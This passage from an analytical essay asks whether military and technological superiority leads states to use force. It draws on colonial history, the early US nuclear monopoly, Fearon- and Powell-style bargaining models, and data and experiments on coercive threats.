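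Technology made conquest cheaper. Headrick writes that the revolution in firearms made the expansion of the later nineteenth century cheap, easy and rapid. He also regards a technological advantage as itself a motive for imperialism, because people who can coerce others at little cost are tempted to do so. This supports the premise that large leads encourage destructive use. But a history of conquests contains few countries that Europeans could have conquered and did not. Siam, for example, was much weaker than Britain or France but kept its independence, partly because both preferred a buffer between their colonies.

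### Ethiopia and Japan

Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion with weapons it had bought from Europe. Emperor Menelik II spent years acquiring rifles and cannon from France, Russia and Italy, which had hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. He kept buying them after the Brussels Act of 1890, in which the colonial powers agreed to restrict arms sales to much of Africa. When Italy invaded, about 17,700 Italian and Eritrean troops met an Ethiopian army of roughly 100,000, most of it with firearms, at Adwa on 1 March 1896. The Italian side lost about 6,000 killed and 3,000 captured, and the Ethiopians may have lost 4,000 to 5,000 killed. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

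Numbers and Italian mistakes also contributed to the Ethiopian victory. The Italian brigades lost touch with one another during a night march, partly because of a bad map, and the Ethiopians attacked them separately. Lanchester's model predicts that superior numbers help most in this situation. But the Mahdists lost to Kitchener despite outnumbering his army two to one, and Menelik's imported rifles and artillery are a large part of the difference between the two outcomes.

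His success lasted about forty years. Italy invaded again in 1935 with mustard gas and hundreds of aircraft, and Ethiopia, which had almost no aircraft, fell within eight months. Ethiopia had closed the earlier gap by buying weapons, but it could not make its own, and it fell behind again when aircraft became important in war.

Japan went further than Ethiopia because it built its own industry. American steam warships forced their way into Tokyo Bay in 1853, and Japan soon had to sign treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. After 1868 a new government hired foreign instructors, introduced conscription, built arsenals and ordered warships from Britain. In May 1905 its fleet, whose four battleships were all built in Britain, destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima. About 5,000 Russians and 117 Japanese died in the battle.

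Japan is therefore strong evidence against the premise that leading states can keep the others behind. It went from unequal treaties to victory over a European great power in about fifty years. It also treated its neighbours much as Europeans had treated theirs, taking Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910, which fits the premise about destructive use. However, Headrick says that most attempts to copy Western technology failed, and gives early nineteenth-century Egypt as an example. If Gilli and Gilli are right about the complexity of modern weapons, a latecomer would find catching up even harder today.

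Headrick also warns against treating the nineteenth-century pattern as a general law. After the Second World War, France, the Soviet Union and the United States all controlled the air in wars against insurgents but lost to them on the ground. He thinks new powers over nature tempt people to use them, but he names the atomic bomb after 1945 as a case in which states resisted the temptation.

### Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the first arsenal

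The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, judges that President Truman mainly wanted to force that surrender, although he also believed the bomb would help him deal with Stalin.

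The United States used its technological lead destructively when it dropped the atomic bomb on Japan, which could not retaliate with the same weapon, within weeks of first testing it. But the two countries were already at war, and American bombers had been burning Japanese cities with ordinary incendiary bombs for months. A single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed around 100,000 people. The atomic bomb greatly increased what one aircraft could destroy. It is much less clear that the bomb made American leaders less restrained, because they had already accepted the destruction of cities.

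The American arsenal stayed small for several years. The official count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
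| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The United States could have done even less at short notice than these figures suggest. In early 1947 the stockpile consisted of parts, with no bomb fully assembled. A team of about forty specialists needed roughly two days to put one together, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry it.

In May 1949 a committee working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, reported on what an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would achieve. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths but concluded that the attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. American planners took this seriously. As Holloway recounts, the war plan they adopted that December assumed that Soviet forces would overrun Western Europe despite the bombing, and that the Allies would have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, much as they had against Germany.

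### Calls for an ultimatum or a war

Some people wanted the United States to start a preventive war, which is one that a state begins because it expects to be weaker later. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread after 1945, but that American leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, says that official discussion never went very far. Both accounts can be true, since officers may discuss and even plan a war that no president seriously considers.

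The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, was one of the bluntest advocates of attacking the Soviet Union. *Life* magazine reported after his death that he had said in 1950 that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. By then the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb. Two public calls for war after that test caused trouble for the Truman administration. Time's *Background For War* reported in 1950 that the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, had suggested that the country consider starting "a war of aggression for peace". The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for similar remarks. According to Time's *The Five Nests*, he had been giving officers at the Air War College three- or four-hour lectures in favour of an atomic attack on Russia.

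These men spoke up when America's advantage had begun to shrink. They argued that the country would soon be vulnerable, which is a different reason for war from confidence in its superiority.

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and opponent of the First World War, is harder to classify. In October 1945 he proposed that the West form a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join it, and wrote that a refusal would justify war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, argues that this was a conditional threat and that Russell never called for war unconditionally. In a private letter of September 1945, Russell said that he "should not dream of advocating" an American war to create a world empire. In 1947 he still thought it highly probable that the Soviet government would give way if the rest of the world threatened war over international control of atomic energy.

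By May 1948 Russell had lost that confidence. In a letter to Walter Marseille, which became public six years later, he endorsed the threat again but added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." Perkins considers this letter the only place where Russell recommended an ultimatum that he expected to fail.

Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, defends Russell by arguing that the threat was meant to prevent war. Douglas Lackey thinks it makes almost no difference that the threat was conditional, since Russell was demanding that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that it would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have remained socialist. The defence works for 1947, when Russell expected Moscow to agree, but not for the Marseille letter, because by then he was recommending a course he expected to lead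 to war.

It is unclear whether an ultimatum would have worked. Using threats to make another state change what it is doing is called compellence, and the milder pressure that America applied had little success. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet side more willing to compromise. According to Holloway, Stalin instead became more stubborn because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite further demands. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, became more cooperative once he saw that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. An explicit threat of war might have had more effect, but it would also have given Stalin more reason to fear looking weak.

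### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly, on certain terms. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power agency, proposed a United Nations authority. The authority would own the world's uranium and run every stage of atomic work that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still have power stations under licence. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

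Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, changed it in ways that made it harder for Moscow to accept. He insisted that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and that this punishment might include an atomic attack. He also wanted the process to start with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States would learn Soviet secrets and could then abandon the plan before giving up anything important.

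The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, which at that time meant that the United States would destroy its own. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, Gromyko would consider ways of enforcing the ban only after it took effect. He also wanted to keep the veto. Each side's plan required the other to take the main risk first. In December 1946 ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a rejection.

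Moscow had reasonable objections. The Office of Net Assessment points out that even after destroying its bombs, the United States would have been the only country that knew from experience how to build them. If the agreement had collapsed, the United States would probably have won the race to rearm. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a similar reading, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Stalin was also reluctant to let foreign managers and inspectors into a closed country.

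Stalin probably would not have accepted a fairer plan, though. He had started a bomb project in 1943 and turned it into a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. Soviet papers collected by the University of Maryland Digital Archive show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or even desirable. The Americans were not much more sincere. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, they had given up hope of international control and were negotiating for propaganda.

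If Moscow read the plan correctly, the United States was trying to preserve its lead by treaty, and the plan failed because it needed the consent of the country it would have kept behind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked better two decades later, when the Soviet Union had its own bombs and shared the American interest in stopping other states from getting them.

### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals that linked western Germany to the American, British and French sectors of Berlin. At the time, the United States had about fifty atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The monopoly therefore did not deter Stalin from starting a serious crisis.

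Truman answered with an airlift that carried more than two million tons of food, coal and other supplies over the next fifteen months. In July he also sent B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to Europe. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy in these years, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The deployment signaled that the United States would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary.

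Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 without firing on the airlift. Fear of the bomb may have been one reason for his restraint, since Holloway thinks the bomb made Soviet policy more cautious as well as more stubborn. But shooting down unarmed transport aircraft would have risked a general war, which Stalin wanted to avoid regardless of the bomb. The episode fits the view that the monopoly helped the United States hold what it already had but could not force the Soviet Union to give anything up.

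### Why the United States held back

The small arsenal explains much of American restraint up to 1948. Thirteen bombs, or even thirty-two, could not have disabled the Soviet Union, which had survived the loss of more than twenty million people in the war against Germany. The explanation is weaker for later years. By 1950 the United States had 299 bombs by the Energy Department's count, and it still did not attack.

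Soviet conventional strength is a better explanation, because it continued to matter as the American nuclear arsenal grew. Even while American bombers were destroying Soviet cities, the Red Army could have taken Western Europe, the region the United States most wanted to protect. This threat gave the Soviet Union a deterrent before it had a bomb. It is also the clearest difference from Omdurman, since the Mahdists could do nothing to London however badly the battle went for them. Monteiro gives essentially the same reason for not counting these years as American supremacy.

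The Office of Net Assessment gives more weight to morality, ranking the American aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason. The bombing of Hiroshima is compatible with this aversion, since a person can accept terrible destruction in a war that someone else began and still refuse to begin one. Truman also seems to have disliked the bomb itself. According to Lilienthal's diary, he told advisers in July 1948 that it was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two months later, he nevertheless endorsed a policy paper that required the country to be ready to use it.

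There was also a political case against war. The diplomat George Kennan argued that Stalin was more patient than Hitler and that Soviet communism would decay if the West contained it. If he was right, there was no need to risk war.

Moral objections had not stopped the colonial wars. Headrick cites the historian Michael Adas, who argues that Europeans took their technological superiority as proof that they were superior to non-white peoples in religion, culture and even biology. The victims of a colonial war also had few friends among the powers that could have objected. Moral restraint may therefore depend on whom the stronger state is thinking of attacking, which would make it less reliable protection than a military deterrent such as the Red Army.

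Many American officials also did not expect the monopoly to end so soon. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They were nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. But the CIA had expected the test to come several years later, and the government had hoped to delay it by buying up the world's known uranium. A government that expects its monopoly to last another ten years has less reason to consider a preventive war.

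Complacency does not seem to have been the main reason for American restraint, because the United States did not attack in the months after the Soviet test, when its leaders knew that their lead was shrinking. Judging from Holloway's figures, by the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had made enough plutonium for only two bombs beyond the one it had tested, while the United States had a stockpile of 170. NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950, considered preventive war and rejected it. It argued that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender, that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Because NSC 68 gave both military and moral reasons, we cannot tell from it which would have been enough alone.

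The Korean War, which began that June, is a partial test. North Korea and China had no atomic bombs and could not threaten American cities, although their Soviet ally had a few bombs. Truman did not use the bomb, even when Chinese troops drove American forces back. Holloway lists the reasons officials gave at the time: there were few good targets, attacks on China might widen the war, America's allies were strongly opposed, and a second use against Asians could damage the American position in Asia. Most of these are practical calculations, and only the last two have much to do with what other people would think of the act. The restraint applied only to the atomic bomb. American aircraft dropped about 635,000 tons of ordinary bombs on Korea, more than they had dropped in the whole Pacific theatre of the Second World War.

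## Why unequal states fight instead of settling

If China had agreed in 1839 to the terms that it accepted after losing the First Opium War, thousands of its people would have lived and Britain would have saved the cost of an expedition. Fighting destroys lives and property, so for almost any war there is a settlement that both governments would have preferred. Yet states still fight, which Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls the central puzzle about war. Wars between unequal states are especially puzzling, because both sides can often guess who will win.

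A technological lead explains why a strong state can demand a lot from a weak one. Showing that the lead also results in war requires explaining why the weak state does not give way and why the strong state does not ask for less.

### The range of possible settlements

Suppose that a strong state and a weak state both want a province worth 1, which they could divide in any proportion. In a war, the strong state would win all of it with probability p. War would also do damage worth c to the strong state and d to the weak state, in the same units. Fighting is then worth p − c to the strong state and 1 − p − d to the weak one, and each prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. The weak state gets more than 1 − p − d if the strong state's share is below p + d. Both therefore prefer any division that gives the strong state between p − c and p + d to war.

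With p = 0.8, c = 0.05 and d = 0.15, the range runs from 0.75 to 0.95. The strong state will get most of the province, but many different deals are possible.

Now suppose better technology cuts the strong state's cost to 0.01, perhaps because drones have replaced pilots. The range becomes 0.79 to 0.95. The strong state would now turn down an offer of 0.77, which it would have accepted before. If the technology also raised its chance of winning to 0.84, the range would become 0.83 to 0.99. In each case the weak state may have to give up more, but both sides still do better by settling, so these changes do not by themselves cause a war.

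These costs are relative to what is at stake, so a state with little to gain from beating its neighbour has a high c, even if it expects few casualties. This is one way to explain why the United States does not attack Canada.

The model assumes that the two sides can divide the prize, but Fearon doubts that this matters much, because states can compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts to avoid fighting over them. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that even when the prize is indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting. The difficulty is that the loser of a lottery might refuse to hand over the prize.

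### Secrets and bluffs

Governments know more about their own weapons, plans and determination than their opponents do, and they have reasons to mislead them. A government with a secret weapon could get better terms by revealing it, but the enemy would then prepare for it. A government that swears to fight to the end may be bluffing to win concessions, and its opponents know this, so its word alone won't convince them.

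Iraq, for example, had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, but for years Saddam Hussein had obstructed the inspectors who could have proved it. After his capture he told American interrogators that he had worried more about showing Iran how weak Iraq was than about the American reaction.

To see how uncertainty leads to war, suppose the strong state in the example does not know how determined the weak state is. War might cost the weak state 0.15, or only 0.02 if its people would bear almost anything to keep the province. The strong state can demand 0.82, which either type of opponent would accept, or 0.95, which only the less determined type would accept. If the opponent refuses, they fight, and war is worth 0.75 to the strong state. The larger demand is the better bet if the chance of facing the less determined type, q, satisfies

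0.95q + 0.75(1 − q) > 0.82

which means q > 0.35. A rational government might therefore make a demand that has a 65 percent chance of causing a war. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, describes the same tension between winning more and avoiding war.

If technology again cuts the strong state's cost to 0.01, war is worth 0.79 to it, and the larger demand is the better bet whenever q is above about 0.19. The strong state will then accept a risk of war as high as 81 percent. So a lower cost of war does make war more likely once the two sides are unsure about each other. Raising p would make no difference until the strong state could demand the whole province, because a better chance of victory adds equally to the value of war and of both settlements. In this example, at least, the danger comes more from the strong state's low cost of fighting than from its high chance of victory.

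Uncertainty does not explain some wars well. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war, the British Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Since Britain lost hope of a deal by learning more, something other than uncertainty must have prevented one.

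### When a lead is about to shrink

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. No authority above states can enforce such a promise, so a state that expects to fall behind may start a preventive war.

Suppose two states compete for a prize of 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war in the first period gets both prizes. The rising state's chance of winning a war is 0.4 in the first period but will be 0.9 in the second. Fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1.

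If the declining state attacks now, it wins with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If it keeps the peace, the rival can offer it at most the whole first prize, worth 1. In the second period, the declining state would have only a 0.1 chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.1, so war would be worth nothing to it and the rival could take the entire second prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.0, and the declining state attacks. The rival would gladly promise to share the second prize, but nobody could enforce that promise.

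If the rival's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9 instead, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9. Peace can still be worth up to 1.0, so a large enough concession in the first period prevents the war.

The example assumes that the rising state dictates the terms in the second period, as it does in Fearon's version of the model. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers. If a war in the second period would cost the rising state 0.1, it would settle for 0.8 and leave 0.2 for the declining state. Peace could then be worth 1.2 to the declining state, which would have no reason to attack. The declining state's bargaining power can therefore prevent a war that would seem inevitable based on military power alone.

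Powell also considers a long series of periods, in which war would destroy a fraction D of the prize. If both states care enough about the future, war follows when the rising state's chance of winning jumps by more than D/(1 − D) from one period to the next. The jump has to exceed 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, but only just over 5 points if it would destroy a twentieth. Technology that makes war less destructive to the prize therefore makes preventive war more likely.

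This problem arises when the leading state expects to lose its advantage quickly. A large but stable lead does not create it. If the rival's chance of winning stayed at 0.4, the leading state could count on at least 0.5 in the second period, and peace could be worth as much as 1.5. The American debate after 1945 fits this pattern, since the best-known calls for war came as the nuclear monopoly ended. Some people fear an attack on a rival's AI programme for the same reason.

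Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, nobody in Washington thought it would invade the United States. In his view, the American government fought partly to stop Iraq from controlling enough oil to gain strong leverage over countries that depended on it. He also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

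An advantage from striking first can also make a stable settlement impossible, since a state that waits gives its enemy the chance to attack first. Suppose the strong state wins with probability 0.90 if it strikes first and 0.72 if the weak state does. With the original costs of 0.05 and 0.15, a settlement deters both from attacking only if it gives the strong state between 0.85 and 0.87. If technology cuts the strong state's cost to 0.01, no settlement can deter both, because the strong state will attack for anything less than 0.89 and the weak state will attack rather than concede more than 0.87. Fearon doubts that this happens often. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he does not find them reasoning this way. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of possible settlements and so make other problems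 harder to solve.

A strong state may also attack because deterrence is expensive. Suppose it costs $10 billion a year to deter a hostile neighbour, and a war to remove the threat would cost $100 billion. A government that looks more than ten years ahead might choose war. If a new technology halved the cost of the war, a government that looks more than five years ahead might choose it too. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war, because most bargaining models leave out the cost of staying armed. The United States and Britain patrolled Iraqi airspace for twelve years before they invaded in 2003, although the expense of the patrols was not their main reason for invading.

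### Why weak states reject threats

If weak states usually gave in to strong ones, inequality would produce obedience more often than war. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) provides evidence on this from 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened to use force if it refused. A threat counts as successful if the target complied in full.

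| Type of threat | Cases | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other cases | 177 | 45.8% |

Stronger states were less successful than weaker ones. Sechser presents these as simple comparisons that do not adjust for other differences between the cases. For example, strong states may make larger demands. The nuclear figures also mix periods. No state had the bomb before 1945, so every threat made between the world wars falls into the last row.

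*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes this pattern to the weak state's fear of further demands. A state that gives in loses what it concedes and may also get a reputation for being easy to push around. The stronger the challenger, the more this reputation matters, because a strong challenger can easily come back for more. Suppose the weak state in the first example thinks it would lose an extra 0.1 in future concessions if it yielded. It will then accept a settlement only if the strong state takes at most 0.85. A strong state that understood this could avoid war by asking for 0.85 or offering something in return. But Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate how much their targets care about reputation, and if this one asks for 0.95, the weak state will fight.

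His main case is Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union demanded several islands, a naval base and part of the Karelian Isthmus, the strip of land between Leningrad and the main Finnish defences. In return it offered a larger but less valuable area in the north. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. About 25,000 Finns and more than 120,000 Soviet soldiers died before Finland made peace in March 1940. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory, more than the Soviet Union had demanded before the war, but it stayed independent.

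The Soviet Union made similar demands of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania that autumn, and all three let it station troops on their territory. It occupied them in June 1940 and annexed them in August. Finland's fear of further demands was reasonable.

By then the Baltic states could also no longer resist, because their first concession had let the Soviet army inside their borders. Powell's model covers concessions like this, which change each side's chance of winning the next war. A series of small concessions need not end in war, because the weak state can reconsider at each step. But a single concession that would sharply change the odds, such as giving up a line of forts, can make it better to fight immediately.

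A challenger therefore has to convince its target both that it will attack if the target refuses and that it will stop if the target complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that greater power makes the threat more believable and the assurance less so. Powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint if they want others to give in peacefully. The evidence comes from a survey of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. The survey is a useful test of how people reason, but it is weaker evidence of how the government of a small country would reason with a hostile army on its border.

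Strong states may have trouble making their threats believable, too. In Sechser's data, half of the threats that came with a show of force succeeded, compared with one in eight of the others. Moving an army to the border is expensive for a poor country, so it suggests the government is serious. A rich country can afford the move more easily, so it is weaker evidence of how long that country would fight.

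### Nuclear threats

Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann later examined whether nuclear weapons help states to coerce others. According to Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their book, nuclear-armed states got their way in 20 percent of their threats and other states in 32 percent. States with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded only 16 percent of the time. (These rates are all lower than those in Sechser's 2011 article, so the two sets are not directly comparable.)

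Sechser and Fuhrmann think a challenger's nuclear threats are hard to believe because its survival is seldom at stake, it usually has conventional forces that could achieve its aims, and a nuclear attack would turn much of the world against it. These considerations, among others, influenced Truman during the Korean War.

Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On the blog Duck of Minerva, he reports that nuclear superiority is strongly associated with winning international crises. Both findings can hold because a state can win a crisis by defending what it already has, as the United States did in Berlin in 1948–49, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. The success rates they find may also reflect which states build nuclear weapons. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* notes that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build them,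 and their disputes may be unusually hard to settle.

Most of the threats in both datasets did not involve nuclear weapons, even though one side had them. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten demands since 1945 that came with an explicit or implied nuclear threat. They judge that three had some success: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

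Ten cases are too few for a success rate of 30 percent to mean much. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) is more useful for its explanation of why the nuclear balance predicts outcomes so poorly. It distinguishes crises that a target could have avoided from threats that take it by surprise. A government that knows its opponent has the bomb and still refuses to back down has already taken the bomb into account. It probably cares a great deal about the dispute, so a reminder of the opponent's arsenal may not change its mind. Japan in 1945 is an example of surprise, since it had no chance to take the atomic bomb into account.

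If this is right, a new weapon gives a state the most leverage before its opponents know about it. But Japan is a poor test of this, because it was already losing a long war and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. We cannot tell from its case how much a surprise threat would achieve in peacetime.

### Wars of the only great power

By Monteiro's count, the United States spent thirteen years at war after the Cold War, fighting Iraq in 1991, Serbia in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq again from 2003. None of these opponents had nuclear weapons or a great power willing to fight for them.

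The lack of a protector is an important part of his argument that unipolarity leads to such wars. During the Cold War, a small country on bad terms with Washington could turn to Moscow. After 1991, it had to give way or find some means of defending itself. Nuclear weapons are the obvious choice, since they would quickly turn it from a minor power into one that could deter the United States. In Powell's model, such a large and rapid shift in power gives the United States a reason to attack before it happens. This can be true even if the United States is not in decline overall, as long as it expects to lose its freedom to attack that particular country.

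Monteiro adds that who fights depends on a great power's strategy. If the United States tries to preserve the existing order or change it in its own favour, he expects it to keep fighting such wars. If it withdraws from the rest of the world, he expects other states to fight each other.

Wohlforth (2012) replied that after the Cold War fewer wars were taking place, and a person was less likely to die in one, than at any time since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century. In his view, Monteiro's measure of years at war amounts to counting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Those two wars soon became fights against insurgents, and they account for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. A theory about how states treat each other does not obviously explain why the United States spent years fighting insurgents.

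Wohlforth also questions what Monteiro is comparing unipolarity with. A world with two great powers is not clearly safer for weak states than a world with one. During the Cold War, small countries could find protectors, but the superpowers' rivalry made many regional wars deadlier. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam, where far more people died than in Kosovo or the 1991 Gulf War.

Wohlforth has the stronger case on whether the world as a whole was peaceful, at least up to 2012. Wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine have since killed hundreds of thousands of people, but they may not count against his case if Lind is right that unipolarity has ended. Monteiro's evidence is more relevant to the premise about destructive use, however, because that premise concerns what the leading states do, and a leading state can fight often even in a peaceful world. Still, Wohlforth reasonably argues that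 unipolarity allowed the American interventions but did not make them necessary. A different president with the same lead could have stayed out of Iraq in 2003.

### Counting wars and counting coercion

Larger historical samples count against the idea that inequality causes war. In a 1992 study of pairs of states between 1816 and 1965, the political scientist Stuart Bremer found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger than the other, although the difference in strength mattered less than whether the two were neighbours.

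The bargaining model may explain why. If the strong state's chance of victory reaches 0.98, even the determined weak state from the earlier example would give up the whole province rather than fight, because war would be worth 0.02 − 0.02 = 0 to it. Its determination no longer affects the outcome, so misjudging it would not lead to war. But Bremer's data end in 1965, before precision-guided weapons and drones made it cheaper to attack a weak state far away, so his finding may hold less well for the states that have such weapons today.

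A low number of wars can also hide a lot of coercion. In 1939 and 1940, the Soviet Union made demands on Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Only Finland fought, so in a list of wars the other three appear to have been at peace with the Soviet Union until it absorbed them. Researchers find that very unequal pairs of states seldom fight, but those pairs include both states with little to fight about, such as the United States and Canada, and states where the weaker one gave in to the stronger one's demands, such as Estonia and the Soviet Union.

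Data on threats have a similar problem. Sechser includes only explicit demands, so his list leaves out states that give way before one is made. Suppose a very strong state wants a concession from a hundred weaker ones. Eighty expect to lose a war and agree in private. The other twenty hold out until they are openly threatened, and then seven comply and thirteen fight. Only 35 percent of the threats succeed, which is close to Sechser's figure for the stronger challengers, yet the strong state gets the concession from eighty-seven countries without fighting. It may also defeat some of the thirteen, just as the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait after Saddam Hussein refused to leave.

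The strong state in this example fights thirteen wars, a lot for any country, even though it is at peace with most of the others. Both Monteiro and Bremer could therefore be right. A leading state may fight often because it has disputes with so many weaker states, even though each dispute is less likely to end in war than one between equals. To measure how much coercion inequality produces, researchers would have to count private demands and concessions as well as wars, and governments have good reasons to keep the demands and concessions secret.

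## How superiority makes leaders readier to use force

Presidents, ministers and generals decide whether to fight, and a large military lead may change their judgement as well as their options. It may make them see more danger abroad. It may also protect them from the political damage caused by the deaths of their own soldiers. The bargaining model leaves out these effects because it treats a state as a single actor that knows what it would lose in a war and weighs those losses correctly.

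### Do the strong see more threats?

In *The Damocles Delusion* (2024), the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy argues that power makes strong states feel less safe. Psychologists have found that people who feel powerful pay less attention to others and rely more on gut feelings and existing beliefs. Governments already tend to be suspicious of one another, so Pomeroy expects this way of thinking to make rivals look more dangerous. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the balance of power, instead expect strong states to feel safe. Kenneth Waltz thought that power gives a state a wider margin of safety, which should let its leaders ignore small dangers.

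In his two main experiments, people imagined leading a country whose neighbour was developing nuclear weapons. Everyone read that there was a 10 percent chance the neighbour would eventually use them to attack. Some read that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour and had a 90 percent chance of stopping the programme by force. Others led a country of similar strength, with a 10 percent chance of success. Only the American version included a much weaker country, with a 5 percent chance. In a third, smaller experiment, Americans were told that their country's power had either risen or declined over the past ten years.

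| Experiment | People | Comparison | Perceived threat | Support for attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2021 | 880 | Much stronger v. equal | +0.25 (ten-point scale) | +0.26 (ten-point scale) |
| United States, 2024 | 1,434 | Much stronger v. much weaker | +0.24 (seven-point scale) | +1.21 (ten-point scale) |
| United States, 2021 | 269 | Rising v. declining | +0.33 (seven-point scale) | Not asked |

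The effects on perceived threat are small, and the one in the third experiment is barely statistically significant. But all three are in the same direction, the opposite of what realists would have predicted.

The much larger American effect on support for attacking has a simpler explanation. A strike with a 90 percent chance of success cuts the risk of nuclear attack from 10 percent to 1 percent, while one with a 5 percent chance cuts it only to 9.5 percent. Even a leader with no extra fear would find the strike with the better odds more attractive. Pomeroy attributes about three-quarters of the effect to intuitive thinking. However, one of his measures of intuition is whether people agree that risky military action now would be better than possible losses later. That is close to asking whether they support the attack, so it is weak evidence of why they do.

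Another experiment gives better evidence that quick thinking makes threats look larger. Pomeroy asked 984 Americans about China and told some of them to answer within 20 seconds. Those people rated China 0.23 points more threatening on a seven-point scale.

In Beijing, the effect of power on perceived threat depended on how hostile people already thought other countries were to China. Pomeroy's figures imply that power raised perceived threat among the more suspicious people and lowered it among the least suspicious. They also imply that, when the two countries were equally powerful, the more suspicious people saw the neighbour as less of a threat. That is odd enough that someone should repeat the experiment before relying on the Beijing result.

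### Russian officials and American documents

Pomeroy also reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite. Those who thought Russia's influence and military strength had grown were more likely to see threats from abroad. A one-unit rise in his index of felt power roughly doubled the odds of calling the United States a threat. It also raised ratings of the danger from NATO expansion and of Ukraine's hostility by 0.18 points each on five-point scales.

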